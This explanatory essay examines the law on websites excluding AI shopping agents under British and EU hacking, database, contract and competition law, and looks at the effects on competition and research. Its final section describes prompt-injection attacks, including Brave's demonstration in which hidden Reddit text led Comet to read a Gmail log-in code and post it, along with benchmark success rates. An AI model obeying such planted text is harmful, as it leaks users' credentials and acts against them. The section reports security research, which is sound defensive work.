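In the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, the UK Parliament made unauthorized access to programs and data a crime. Under section 1, a person commits the offense if:

- he "causes a computer to perform any function" and does so in order to secure access to programs or data, whichever computer they are on;
- the access he intends is unauthorized;
- he knows this when he causes the computer to act.

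The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the defendant caused any loss, got past a barrier, or even reached the data he wanted.

Under section 17, a person secures access to data if he alters, copies or uses it, or has it displayed, by causing a computer to do something. His access is unauthorized if he is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is.

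Suppose a British shop writes to the developer of a local agent to forbid the agent from visiting its site, and a customer then asks the agent to buy a water filter there. Her instruction makes her laptop request and display the shop's pages, so she secures access to the shop's data. But she has an account with the shop and has never heard of the letter. Even if the shop's refusal covers her visit, she doesn't know that her access is unauthorized, and the offense requires that knowledge. A pop-up like the one Amazon showed to Muse's users would weaken this defense.

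### Why "causes" may reach the developer

The developer has read the letter, so it can't claim not to know of the refusal. In the United States, the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity because it took access to mean entry and considered that only the customer's browser had entered Amazon's computers. The British offense does not require the defendant's computer to enter anything. A developer whose server instructs a customer's laptop to click on a product causes the laptop to perform a function. The shop's server then sends out a page, and the developer receives a screenshot of it. Displaying data and copying it both count as access under section 17.

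English judges have read these words literally. In a case from the early 1990s, a man typed commands into a supplier's computer to get a discount he wasn't entitled to. His lawyer argued that the offense was aimed at using one computer to hack into another. The Court of Appeal refused to read "other" into the statute, as the High Court recounts in *Szilard Bellencs v Hungary* (2023).

A developer could reply that the customer causes the access, which is the reasoning the Ninth Circuit applied to similar words in California's CDAFA. English criminal law gives this reply some support, because a free and informed decision by another person usually breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had supplied heroin to someone who then injected himself. With an agent, however, the customer decides first and the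 developer's server chooses the clicks afterwards, so her instruction can't break the chain in the same way. If the agent stops for her approval before paying, the purchase is more clearly her act than the opening of the earlier pages.

The developer could argue that it honestly believed the customer's permission was enough. If the court accepted this, the developer would not have known that its access was unauthorized, regardless of the shop's letter. Arguing that it had no particular shop in mind would not help, because the Act does not require intent directed at any particular data or computer.

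Section 3A makes it a separate offense to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used to commit a section 1 offense or to help someone commit one. The developer of a shopping agent is at little risk as long as its customers don't know that they lack permission. The risk would grow if many of them had seen a warning and carried on.

Section 1 of the Act mostly applies only if the defendant or the computer holding the data was in the UK when the defendant acted. If a shop in Leeds keeps its website on servers in Dublin, the section may not cover visitors in the United States, though it can still cover visitors in the UK.

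### Whose consent counts

The leading case on consent is *Allison*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1999. A credit analyst at American Express in Florida could open customer accounts she had not been assigned. She did so and passed on information that her accomplices used to forge credit cards and obtain large sums of money. According to SCL's *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates' Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999), the Lords held that permission to open one account was not permission to open others "of the same kind". The analyst knew she had no permission for these accounts, so her access was unauthorized.

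An American court might well decide differently after *Van Buren*. If the analyst's log-in opened the accounts, her employer's instructions would not obviously have made her access unauthorized, as they did in Britain. A British site therefore seems able to limit a visitor's permission simply by stating the limit, if the visitor knows about it. The Lords also rejected the reasoning of an earlier decision, *DPP v. Bignell*, which had cleared two police officers who obtained car records for private purposes, much as Van Buren did.

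Lord Hobhouse, who gave the leading speech, added that permission must extend to the "actual kind of access secured". A shop could argue that a visit by an agent is a different kind of access from a visit by hand. The customer could answer that section 17 describes access by what happens to the data, not by who or what carries it out. This seems the better reading, but it leaves developers open to challenge, because a shop that has agreed only to let its customer view a page may not have agreed to let someone else copy the page onto a server.

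Who can give consent matters even more to the developer. Under *Power Ventures*, once a site has objected, an American company needs the site's permission as well as the user's. The British Act requires consent from "any person" entitled to control access. If a customer is entitled to decide who sees her order history, her consent might be enough even if the shop refuses.

*Bellencs* supports this argument a little. Hungary wanted to extradite a man who had used illegally copied programs on his own laptop, and the High Court had to decide whether he would have committed a section 1 offense in Britain. Mrs Justice Heather Williams held that he did not control access to the programs just because he owned and operated the laptop, because "control" means the right to authorize and forbid access. But she was not satisfied that the copyright owners had this right. If a friend had bought the programs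 and let him copy them, she wrote, the friend might have been entitled to consent.

By analogy, a customer might be entitled to let an agent see her own orders. The analogy is imperfect because a software buyer has the program on her own computer, while the order history is on the shop's servers. The shop will also argue that it never gave its customers the right to let anyone else in, and a term in the account agreement that forbids sharing access would strengthen that argument.

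### What a site consents to by being online

A website owner who has said nothing about agents has probably consented to some visits by opening the site to the public. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), the High Court considered how far this implied consent goes. David Lennon was 16 when an insurance company, Domestic & General, dismissed him after three months. He then set a program to send the company emails until someone stopped it. It sent at least half a million, most of which appeared to come from the company's human resources manager.

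A youth court had dismissed the case against Lennon on the ground that an email server exists to receive emails, but the High Court disagreed. Mr Justice Jack reasoned that a householder lets strangers walk up the path to his door but doesn't consent to burglars or to having his letter box "choked with rubbish". He suggested asking what Lennon would have expected the company to say if he had asked for permission first. The case concerned an older version of section 3, which deals with impairing computers, but consent has a similar role in section 1.

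That question is easy to answer for a developer that has received a letter from Amazon, but harder for a customer visiting a shop that sells to anyone and has never mentioned agents. Lord Justice Keene, the other judge, thought a company might be taken to accept harmless unwanted emails if it doesn't set its server to exclude them. On that view, a shop that dislikes agents but neither blocks them nor tells them to leave would have trouble showing that their visits are unauthorized.

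Lennon's disguise also counted against him, although Jack left open whether a harmless joke sent under a false name would be unauthorized. An agent that sends Chrome's user-agent string while placing a real customer's order is very different from a malicious impostor. The agent would look worse if its developer changed the string to defeat a block. Lennon changed the senders' addresses for that purpose in the last hours of his attack.

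### Why a British site is unlikely to rely on the Act

The Act contains only criminal offenses, so a shop can't use it to sue a developer for damages or an injunction, as Amazon did under the CFAA. The shop would have to persuade the police to act or pay for a private prosecution, and the police have more serious cases. In July 2026 a London court sentenced two young men to five and a half years each for a hack of Transport for London that caused an estimated £29 million in damage. The investigation took nearly two years, according to *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026).

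A British site would more likely sue for breach of contract. English law also has a tort of inducing breach of contract, which requires the defendant to know about the contract and intend the breach but doesn't require any further wrong. A developer whose customers have accepted a ban on agents might therefore be easier to sue in London than in California. However, unfair terms don't bind consumers in Britain, and a customer could argue that a ban is unfair if, for instance, she needs the software because of a disability.

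In May 2026 the British government announced that it would reform the Computer Misuse Act as part of a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. The changes are meant to give security researchers clearer legal cover when they test systems for weaknesses, according to SC Media UK's *The King's Speech*. The police would also get Cybercrime Risk Orders, which could restrict what a suspected hacker does before there is enough evidence to prosecute. Poireault reports that officials expect these orders in late 2027 or early 2028. The proposals would not settle the main uncertainty for shopping agents, which is whose consent counts.

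### The EU's test: infringing a security measure

EU countries have their own criminal codes, but Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems sets a minimum. Except in minor cases, Article 3 requires them to punish anyone who intentionally accesses an information system "without right" and does so "by infringing a security measure". Access is without right if the system's owner or another right holder has not authorized it, or if national law does not permit it. A site's refusal may therefore meet the "without right" requirement.

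An agent that uses its customer's valid log-in has probably not infringed a security measure. The password is meant to keep out people who don't have it, and the customer has used hers as the shop intended. This is true whether she logs in on her own laptop or through a remote browser on the developer's servers. The directive's preamble adds that access should not lead to criminal liability if it is unauthorized only because it breaches terms of service. Preambles are not binding, but courts use them to interpret a directive's articles.

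Accessing data with a working password can still be an offense in Germany. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for opening a software company's database with a password he had found in the company's program. Anyone who looked could read the password, but nobody had given it to him for that purpose. A shopper's AI agent is in a much better position, because the shopper chose the password and gave it to the agent for the task. The German offense also covers only data "not intended" for the person who obtains it, and a customer's order history is presumably intended for that customer.

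Getting past a block is riskier. The directive doesn't define a security measure, and a site could argue that its bot filter is one because it protects customers' accounts from thieves. A developer would reply that a filter that lets every human through to a public product page protects the site's advertising income. The site's argument is more convincing for a filter on the log-in page, where thieves could use stolen passwords.

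Because the directive sets only a minimum, national laws can go further. French law punishes anyone who fraudulently enters or stays in a computer system, even if they infringe no security measure. The French blogger Olivier Laurelli found a health agency's internal documents through a Google search and downloaded them. The courts did not convict him for entering the system, because no barrier had blocked his way. But he admitted having seen a log-in request on the website's home page, and in 2015 France's highest court upheld his conviction for staying. A customer who lets her agent continue after a pop-up notice to leave might face a similar argument in France, although she would say that she was in her own account and did nothing fraudulent.

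### The database right

Since 1996 EU law has given special protection to databases whose makers invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The maker can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of the contents, and from repeatedly and systematically taking small parts in a way that harms the maker. The protection lasts 15 years and covers facts such as prices, which copyright does not. Only makers based in the EU qualify, and Britain now has its own version for British makers.

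The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided in a 2004 case about British horse-racing fixtures that the cost of creating data does not count towards legal protection for a database. A shop that sets its own prices therefore has a weak claim to protection for its price list, while a marketplace that collects and checks listings from thousands of outside sellers has a stronger one.

A single agent looking for a water filter takes a tiny part of any such database, so a site would have to object to what the developer does for all of the agent's users combined. Two decisions about search engines show how it might do so. In *Innoweb v. Wegener* (2013), a Dutch search engine for car advertisements passed its users' searches on to other companies' websites in real time. Each user saw only a few results, but the Court of Justice held that the search engine was reusing a substantial part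 of the database because it let people search all of it without visiting the original website.

In *CV-Online Latvia* (2021), the Court of Justice was more favorable to newcomers. A company called Melons had indexed the job advertisements on CV-Online's website for its own search engine. The results showed the job title, employer, place and date, and linked to the original advertisement. The court held that copying and indexing a database this way counts as extraction and reuse, but that the database's maker can forbid it only if it threatens the maker's chance to recover its investment. National courts must balance that interest against those of users and competitors, who may want to build new products from the same information.

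A shopping agent that sends orders to a marketplace brings it sales, which makes such a threat harder to show. The marketplace could point to lost advertising income if that income pays for collecting and checking its listings. An agent that reads the listings and then buys elsewhere would do more damage. The developer of a local agent could also argue that each customer is extracting a small part for herself.

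### The two Ryanair rulings

A database owner can have more freedom when the database lacks special protection. PR Aviation, a Dutch company, ran a website where people could compare low-cost flights and book them for a commission. It automatically took fares from data linked to Ryanair's website. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box accepting terms that prohibited automated extraction for commercial purposes without a license from Ryanair. Ryanair sued in the Netherlands, where the courts found that its flight data did not qualify for the database right.

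PR Aviation then argued that a different part of the database directive should apply to Ryanair's data. Under that part, the owner of a protected database may not prevent a lawful user from extracting small parts of it for any purpose, and a contract that says otherwise is void. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice rejected the argument because the directive does not apply to a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects. The directive therefore doesn't stop the owner of such a database from restricting its use by contract.

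Oddly, an owner who has invested too little to earn the right can impose stricter terms than one who has earned it. A marketplace with a protected database may be unable to enforce a ban on collecting "any" prices against a customer whose agent takes only a few, while a shop with an unprotected price list doesn't have this problem. The marketplace could argue that it forbids only the software and lets the customer copy the prices by hand. The customer has a decent answer, because the directive's definition of extraction covers transfers "by any means".

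The Court of Justice did not decide whether PR Aviation had agreed to Ryanair's terms, which is a question of national law. National law also determines whether a term is fair to a consumer. In 2023, the Irish High Court enforced Ryanair's terms against Flightbox, a Polish company that scraped the airline's fares for online travel agents.

In April 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned a decision that Ryanair had won in Hamburg under unfair competition law. Ryanair wanted to stop a travel portal that searched its website automatically and booked flights for customers. The federal court held that Ryanair's interest in bringing travelers to its own website, to see advertisements and book extras, did not outweigh the benefit of the portal, which made prices easier to compare. Amazon has a similar interest in keeping customers on its pages, so the ruling makes it harder for a German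 site to use unfair competition law against shopping agents.

The German judges indicated that bypassing a technical measure that blocks automated searches could be unfair, so using one may strengthen a site's case. But they indicated that the box next to Ryanair's terms was not such a measure. A breach of contract claim raises separate issues, and European competition law may also limit what a dominant site can refuse.

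### The same purchase under three legal systems

These British and European rulings concerned employees, scrapers and travel portals, not AI agents. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026, but it covers how agents handle personal data, not a site's right to refuse them. The table therefore applies older law to AI agents. The American column follows the Ninth Circuit.

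| What happens | United States | Britain | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A local agent uses the customer's log-in after the site has told the developer to stop | The customer is the visitor, so the developer is probably not liable for hacking | The developer may commit an offense if the customer's consent is not enough | Probably no offense under the directive's minimum rules |
| A cloud agent does the same | The developer is at serious risk under *Power Ventures* | Much the same as for a local agent | Much the same as for a local agent |
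| The developer changes the agent to get past a block | Evidence that it knew of the refusal, and possibly circumvention | Evidence that it knew its access was unauthorized | Possibly an offense, and possibly unfair competition in Germany |
| An agent reads a few prices on public pages | Probably no hacking claim | An offense only if the visitor knows that the site has refused it | Probably no offense and no breach of the database right |
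| The customer has accepted terms that ban agents | Breach of contract | Breach of contract, if the term is fair | Breach of contract, if the term is fair and the database directive does not override it |

Whether an agent runs on the customer's laptop or the developer's servers matters most under American law. In Britain the developer causes the access in both cases, and in the EU the log-in is equally valid in both. A developer that designs its agent around the Ninth Circuit's ruling, by sending every request from the customer's own device, therefore gains little protection in Britain. This is of little benefit to British sites, however, as long as only prosecutors can use the Computer Misuse Act to obtain a penalty and the police give priority to catching hackers.

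## Effects on competition, users and research

An online shop that can keep agents out can also decide which agents its customers may use there. This matters for competition if the shop runs its own agent or earns money from advertising, and Amazon does both. But requiring shops to admit every agent would take away some of their control over websites they built and pay for. Courts and regulators have weighed similar interests in disputes about ski lifts, bank log-ins and WhatsApp.

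### A shop with agents of its own

Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon and can't compare prices across websites, as McSherry and colleagues point out in their brief for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others. An outside agent could find that a filter costs $24 on Amazon and $19 at a hardware store, and order it from the store. If Amazon keeps that agent out, the comparison omits the world's largest seller and becomes much less useful. The customer can still use Rufus, but Amazon has little reason to let it send her elsewhere.

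Amazon also runs an agent that shops on other companies' websites. With Buy for Me, which it began testing in April 2025, a customer can order another company's product in Amazon's app, and Amazon's software enters the customer's name, address and payment details on that company's site. Some small retailers later complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out by email. The opt-out is consistent with Amazon's demand that agents respect a site's decision not to participate. But a small retailer has to discover the listing before it can opt out, whereas Amazon can afford to build filters and go to court.

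Perplexity argued in its public reply to Amazon's demands that "easier shopping means more transactions and happier customers", and that Amazon objected because it wanted to show people advertisements. Amazon's advertising income gives it that motive. It may also be worried about security, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason matters to Amazon.

Keeping out comparison tools could raise prices. McSherry and colleagues write that airlines such as Southwest undermined fare comparison services and could then raise fares, sometimes by more than 20%, at an estimated cost to travelers of $7.3 billion a year. That estimate, which they take from a 2021 law review article, depends on assumptions about what fares would otherwise have been and concerns flight comparison websites. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for shopping agents.

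The brief also warns that a broad right to exclude tools would cover password managers and screen readers. In 2020 Facebook threatened liability under hacking laws against the developers of the Friendly Social Browser, which changes how users experience Facebook. A screen reader that only reads a page aloud probably isn't an "agent" under Amazon's terms. But for some blind customers, software that also fills in the forms may be the easiest way to shop.

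### What a site stands to lose

The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, supported Amazon in the appeal. It argues that publishers can pay for journalism only if they control who reads it. An investigation can cost a newsroom $300,000 and take six months of a reporter's time. Publishers recover such costs mainly through subscriptions and advertising, and advertisers want to know that they are reaching people. Some publishers also earn commissions, but only when a human reader follows a product link and buys something.

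The brief reports that after the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* introduced registration, the rate at which readers became subscribers rose by 60.4% and revenue by 50.7%. These figures show that publishers can earn more by restricting human readers' access, but they don't measure what a publisher loses when a paying subscriber has an agent read an article to her. The loss would be much larger if the agent's developer kept the article and used it to answer other people's questions, and a publisher could forbid that reuse without forbidding the subscriber's agent.

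For a shop, the argument about free-riding depends on where the customer buys. An agent that orders a filter from Amazon brings Amazon a sale, but one that chooses the filter using Amazon's reviews and photographs and then orders it elsewhere uses Amazon's investment without paying for it. Shoppers did the same long before agents existed, when they looked at a television in a store and bought it from a cheaper competitor. Stores mostly had to accept this, but software can now compare and buy this way for millions of customers at almost no cost.

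Failed orders give shops a better reason to object. If the agent orders the wrong size, the customer will probably complain to Amazon, which has to respond and may have to pay for the return. The developer, who could fix the agent, bears none of this cost. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that outside agents often got prices and delivery estimates wrong, though he also expected Amazon to work with some of them eventually. Ryanair found such costs hard to prove in court, so a shop could reasonably want to avoid them in advance by refusing agents or requiring their developers to pay for mistakes.

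Businesses generally choose their partners, and the News/Media Alliance would apply this principle strictly. A footnote in its brief says that a user may give an agent access to a website "if, and only if," the website's operator has reached an agreement with the agent's developer. On that view, a subscriber could not have her agent open even one article unless the publisher had an agreement with the agent's developer.

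### Journalists and researchers

A company is unlikely to make such a deal with someone investigating it. The *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed jointly with the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that journalists and researchers need automated tools because the websites they study are too large to examine by hand. McSherry and colleagues recount, for example, that ProPublica used software that posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime membership and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. In an experiment on Airbnb, researchers used browser automation to contact hosts and found that the hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names.

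Other projects work almost exactly as a local agent does. Volunteers for the Citizen Browser Project installed a browser that shared what they saw in their Facebook and YouTube feeds. Meta threatened legal action against New York University's Ad Observatory, whose browser extension let Facebook users share the political ads they saw. Meta said a settlement with the FTC required it to act, but the agency replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

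One measure of how legal threats affect research is a 2023 survey of 167 academics and researchers, cited in the ACLU's brief. Respondents reported that over 100 studies of X, including work on child safety, had been diverted, stalled or canceled, and more than half feared that X would sue them over their findings or data. However, X had ended free access to its data for researchers earlier that year, so many projects may have stopped because the data became too expensive. The survey shows that research suffered when a platform restricted access, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from fear of lawsuits, or from hacking law in particular.

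The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, accepts that journalists may scrape public web pages and that courts and officials have at times applied the CFAA too broadly, but it objects to scraping pages behind a log-in. The disagreement over those pages matters because platforms show different advertisements and prices to different people, and researchers often need volunteers' accounts to see them.

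The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet makes research tools that run on volunteers' own computers safer under the hacking statutes. It doesn't protect researchers from breach-of-contract claims, and a platform can still close their accounts, as Facebook did to the researchers behind the Ad Observatory. An exception for research in the public interest, which the Knight Institute has asked Congress to create, would help researchers more than a narrow reading of "access" in those statutes.

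### Why antitrust law rarely opens the door

An excluded developer might argue that a powerful site is illegally monopolizing a market, but American antitrust law presumes that a company may choose whom it deals with. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and had for years sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell Highlands lift tickets even at the full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because Aspen Skiing had given up sales and its customers' goodwill without a convincing business reason, apparently to hurt its smaller rival.

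The Court narrowed this exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon to share its telephone network with competitors. A law firm that used one of these competitors sued, arguing that Verizon had violated antitrust law by filling the competitor's orders badly. Writing for the Court, Justice Antonin Scalia gave three reasons for caution about forced sharing: it can discourage companies from investing, it requires judges to set prices and terms, and it may help competitors collude. He placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so the Court could infer little about its motives from its conduct.

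In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the Ninth Circuit described the exception as having three elements:

- the company ended a voluntary and profitable course of dealing;
- its only conceivable reason was to sacrifice short-term benefits in order to earn more later by excluding competition;
- it already sells the product in question to other, similar customers.

Perplexity would struggle to prove any of the three elements. Amazon never agreed to admit Perplexity's agents, and objected to them before Comet existed. It can cite security and failed orders as reasons for the ban. If the ban also protects Amazon's current advertising income, the motive Perplexity finds most objectionable, then Amazon isn't sacrificing short-term profit. An excluded developer could prove the third element more easily if Amazon sold access to other agents.

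The developer would also have to show that the site has monopoly power, which most shops lack. Amazon is the most likely exception, but it competes with Walmart and thousands of other online stores, and a court would first have to decide which of them are in the same market as Amazon.

Excluded companies had little success with earlier antitrust claims. Power Ventures accused Facebook of monopolization, pointing out that Facebook itself asked new users for their email passwords to import their contacts. The trial court dismissed the claim. Another judge dismissed hiQ's antitrust claims against LinkedIn in 2020.

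A developer could instead challenge the ban as a restriction on customers, but this theory also looks weak in the United States. Courts sometimes strike down contracts that bind so many customers that competitors can't reach enough of them, but Amazon's customers remain free to use the agent in any other shop.

### A ban on sharing bank log-ins

A German competition authority succeeded with a similar theory against the country's banks. From about 2005, a start-up called Sofortüberweisung let people pay online shops by bank transfer. Customers gave it their PIN and a one-time code, which it used to log in to their bank and make the transfer. The banks had started a competing service, Giropay, at around the same time, and their standard terms barred customers from giving these codes to outside payment services.

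The banks' defense closely resembles Amazon's. They said the clauses' "sole purpose" was to keep online banking secure and protect data, according to the legal news service Out-Law. The Bundeskartellamt rejected this defense and declared the clauses illegal, as it announced in *Restriction of online payment services by German banking industry* (2016). It accepted that the banks had a legitimate interest in security, but found that the rules were not a necessary part of a consistent security concept and that they impeded cheaper competitors. The banks had also weakened their argument because some of their own apps let customers enter their log-ins for other banks, according to Payment & Banking's *The Federal Court of Justice-defeat of the German Banking Associations*, a critical account on a trade blog.

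The authority suspended immediate enforcement of its decision, and the banks used the disputed terms until January 2018. An appeals court in Düsseldorf upheld the decision in January 2019, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice later ruled against the banks too. By then the ruling had little practical effect because, according to one of the blog's contributors, the market had moved on.

It is unclear how much the ban held back competition. The authority found that the ban had significantly impeded outside payment services, but *Payment & Banking* reports that Sofortüberweisung overtook Giropay while it was in force. Sofortüberweisung might have grown faster without the warnings to customers, but nobody seems to have measured this. The start-up was also at fault, because it read more account data than it needed to make a payment.

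The decision is of limited use against Amazon because the German banks had agreed on their terms together. Competition law treats agreements between competitors much more strictly than one company's own decisions. If the largest online shops jointly adopted a ban on agents, they would face this stricter treatment in both the United States and Europe.

### Licensed access instead of a ban

The EU settled the banks' dispute by legislation. Its second Payment Services Directive, which applied from January 2018, requires banks to let licensed services read a customer's account or start payments from it if the customer consents, even if the service has no contract with the bank. A document from the German parliament, the Bundestag, quotes a passage saying that terms meant to keep log-in codes safe should not deter customers from using other companies' services.

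In return, the directive requires the service to identify itself to the bank each time, use only the data it needs for the customer's request, and carry insurance or a similar guarantee. If a payment goes wrong, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the service if the service was at fault. A bank may refuse access if it has objective evidence of fraud or unauthorized use, but it must report the refusal to its regulator.

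These rules address most of the objections that shops raise against agents. The service can't pose as the customer's browser, and the company that causes a failed payment pays for it. The bank can still refuse, but only for reasons that a regulator can check. The same approach would be harder to apply to shops, which sell everything from concert tickets to medicines and have no common regulator. Banks already had regulators, and a transfer involves much the same steps at every bank. Licensing could also be too expensive for a small developer.

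The directive has not ended the disputes. In a 2023 review, the European Commission found that payment services still faced obstacles, including poor interfaces at some banks. In Britain, which has its own version of the system, open banking passed 15 million users in 2025, though that figure doesn't measure whether they pay less.

### WhatsApp's ban on AI assistants

The case closest to a ban on AI agents concerns Meta's terms for WhatsApp. Companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity offered their AI assistants to WhatsApp users through an interface that lets businesses connect their systems to the app. In October 2025, Meta introduced terms that, from January 15, 2026, banned general-purpose assistants other than its own.

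Italy's competition authority acted first. It announced on December 24, 2025 that it had ordered Meta to suspend the terms during its investigation because they could cause "serious and irreparable harm to competition" (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025). Meta objected that chatbots strained systems not designed for them and that the authority was treating WhatsApp as an app store, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2025). In April 2026, the European Commission extended its own investigation to Italy, which deprived the Italian authority of jurisdiction (MLex, *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case*, 2026). The Italian case ended in June without a final decision on whether Meta had broken the law.

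In March 2026, under pressure from the European Commission, Meta readmitted competing assistants to WhatsApp for a fee. In May it offered them a month of free access (Hancock, 2026, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the terms that had applied before October 2025, because it considered the fee equivalent to a ban in practice. The order is based on a preliminary view of the case, and the full investigation continues (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). The order will last until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

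In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that competitors didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified the ban and that the fee restored meaningful access (MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. It can overturn such orders or put them on hold, as it did in 2001 with one against the data company IMS Health (Houthoff's *A rare show of force*, 2026).

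The harm in this case is also a prediction, and if the Commission's order works, there may never be any harm to measure. The Commission acted early because it feared that competitors would leave the market before it could finish its investigation. Teresa Ribera, its competition chief, said that authorities had reacted too slowly in the past.

A developer that Amazon has excluded could cite the Meta case in Europe, but the facts differ in an important way. The Commission objected to Meta refusing access to an infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". Meta had let assistants in and then shut them out, much as the company in *Aspen* ended its joint ticket. Amazon built its store for customers and sellers and has never opened it to outside agents in general. The developer would also have to show that Amazon dominates a market in Europe. The Commission's approach would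 apply more readily to a dominant site that offered tools to agents and later withdrew them from a competitor. This gives a cautious site a reason not to offer such tools.

### The price of access to American banks

The United States also tried to create a right of access to bank data. A 2010 law entitles consumers to their financial data, and in October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement it. Banks would have had to share a customer's data, free of charge, with companies the customer had authorized. Those companies could have collected only what they reasonably needed to provide the service the customer requested.

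A Kentucky bank and two banking associations sued immediately. After the administration changed, the CFPB told the court that its rule was unlawful, then announced in the summer of 2025 that it would rewrite the rule. Among other things, it asked whether banks should be able to charge. In October 2025 the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it finished the rewrite, and the agency had not published a new one by the end of that year.

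In July 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, told the companies that collect bank data for financial apps that it would start charging them. According to an internal memo that CNBC reported, these companies had sent the bank 1.89 billion data requests in June, and customers had initiated only 13% of them. If these figures are accurate, the bank had some reason to ask for payment, and a shop whose servers receive constant price checks from agents could make the same argument. App developers replied that the fees would make some services unaffordable and that the data belonged to the customers.

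By November, JPMorgan had signed agreements with the companies behind more than 95% of these requests, including Plaid, the largest. Customers therefore kept their access, but the terms aren't public. It is still unknown whether customers will pay more for their apps as a result.

### Who gains when access depends on deals

Without a legal right of access, agents will probably reach large sites through negotiated agreements as well. Developers with many users or something else to offer are best placed to negotiate. Meta, for example, can bring a shop millions of customers. A start-up with 5,000 users has little to offer Amazon, and nobody can sign a contract for a free agent that people run on their own laptops.

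Large sites benefit because they can charge for access and set conditions that protect their advertising. A site might allow an agent to place orders but forbid it to compare prices, which would make the agent much less useful. Small shops are in a weaker position because they can't easily refuse an agent that sends them many customers. They may do better if a company such as Shopify negotiates for all of its merchants.

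Customers would also benefit from these deals. An agent with the site's cooperation should make fewer mistakes, and the contract can settle who pays for a wrong order. But a developer that receives a commission from some shops has a reason to send its users to them, and those users may not know about the commission. An agent without deals would be less reliable but might give more impartial advice.

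Open access also helps large companies. Meta complained that the Commission's order let OpenAI and "some of the largest companies in the world" use for free a service that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some force, because free access saves OpenAI more money than it saves a start-up. A fee based on the actual cost of an agent's visits, and equal for all developers, would answer much of the objection. But somebody would have to calculate and check that cost, which American courts are reluctant to do under *Trinko*.

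Amazon's block on Muse could provide better evidence of what happens when customers lose an agent. The injunction against Comet never took effect, but since September 20 many people who had been able to send an agent to Amazon have had to shop there themselves or send the agent elsewhere. Meta and Amazon could both see from their records whether these customers paid more, bought less or changed shops. Neither appears to have published such figures, and each has a lawsuit or a product to protect. The Ninth Circuit wrote that a ban on Comet would limit consumer choice, but the size of that effect is unknown.

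## Effects on safety: whether exclusion restrains harmful agents

A website's power to turn agents away might also protect people who never visit that website. If agents do most of their damage on other companies' services, and those companies can refuse the dangerous ones, developers have a reason to build safer agents. This argument depends on four premises:

1. An agent has to use other companies' services to do harm.
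2. Those companies can recognize a harmful agent.
3. The law supports them when they refuse it.
4. Refusals lead developers to build safer agents.

The premises hold better for some dangers than for others. An outsider can mislead an agent with text on a web page. An agent can make a mistake with its user's money or data. An agent can also break into systems that nobody asked it to enter, which happened repeatedly in 2026.

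### Instructions hidden on a page

In a prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a product review. The model receives this text together with its user's task and can't reliably tell which words come from the user. An outsider could therefore write a water filter review that instructs AI agents to buy a more expensive filter.

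In August 2025 the browser company Brave demonstrated a more serious attack on Perplexity's Comet. Its researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarize the page. Comet looked up the user's email address, opened the user's Gmail to read a one-time log-in code, and posted both in a reply to the comment. The demonstration showed that such an attack was possible but did not measure how often one would succeed.

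WASP, a benchmark that Evtimov and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, measured how often attacks on AI agents succeed. The researchers gave agents ordinary tasks on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a website for programmers, where the attacker could only post text, as any user could. Depending on the model and setup, agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, but they achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%. The researchers called this "security by incompetence", since a more capable agent might have completed the attack.

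Developers have reported progress in their own tests. OpenAI tested its first browsing agent, Operator, on 31 prompt injection scenarios when it released the agent in January 2025. The attacks worked in 62% of cases without safeguards and in 23% with them. Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome that August with 123 attacks and reduced the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. In November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker that adapted its attempts. These tests differ too much to compare. The models are also no longer current, so the rates for the agents that reached the mass market in late 2026 may be quite different.

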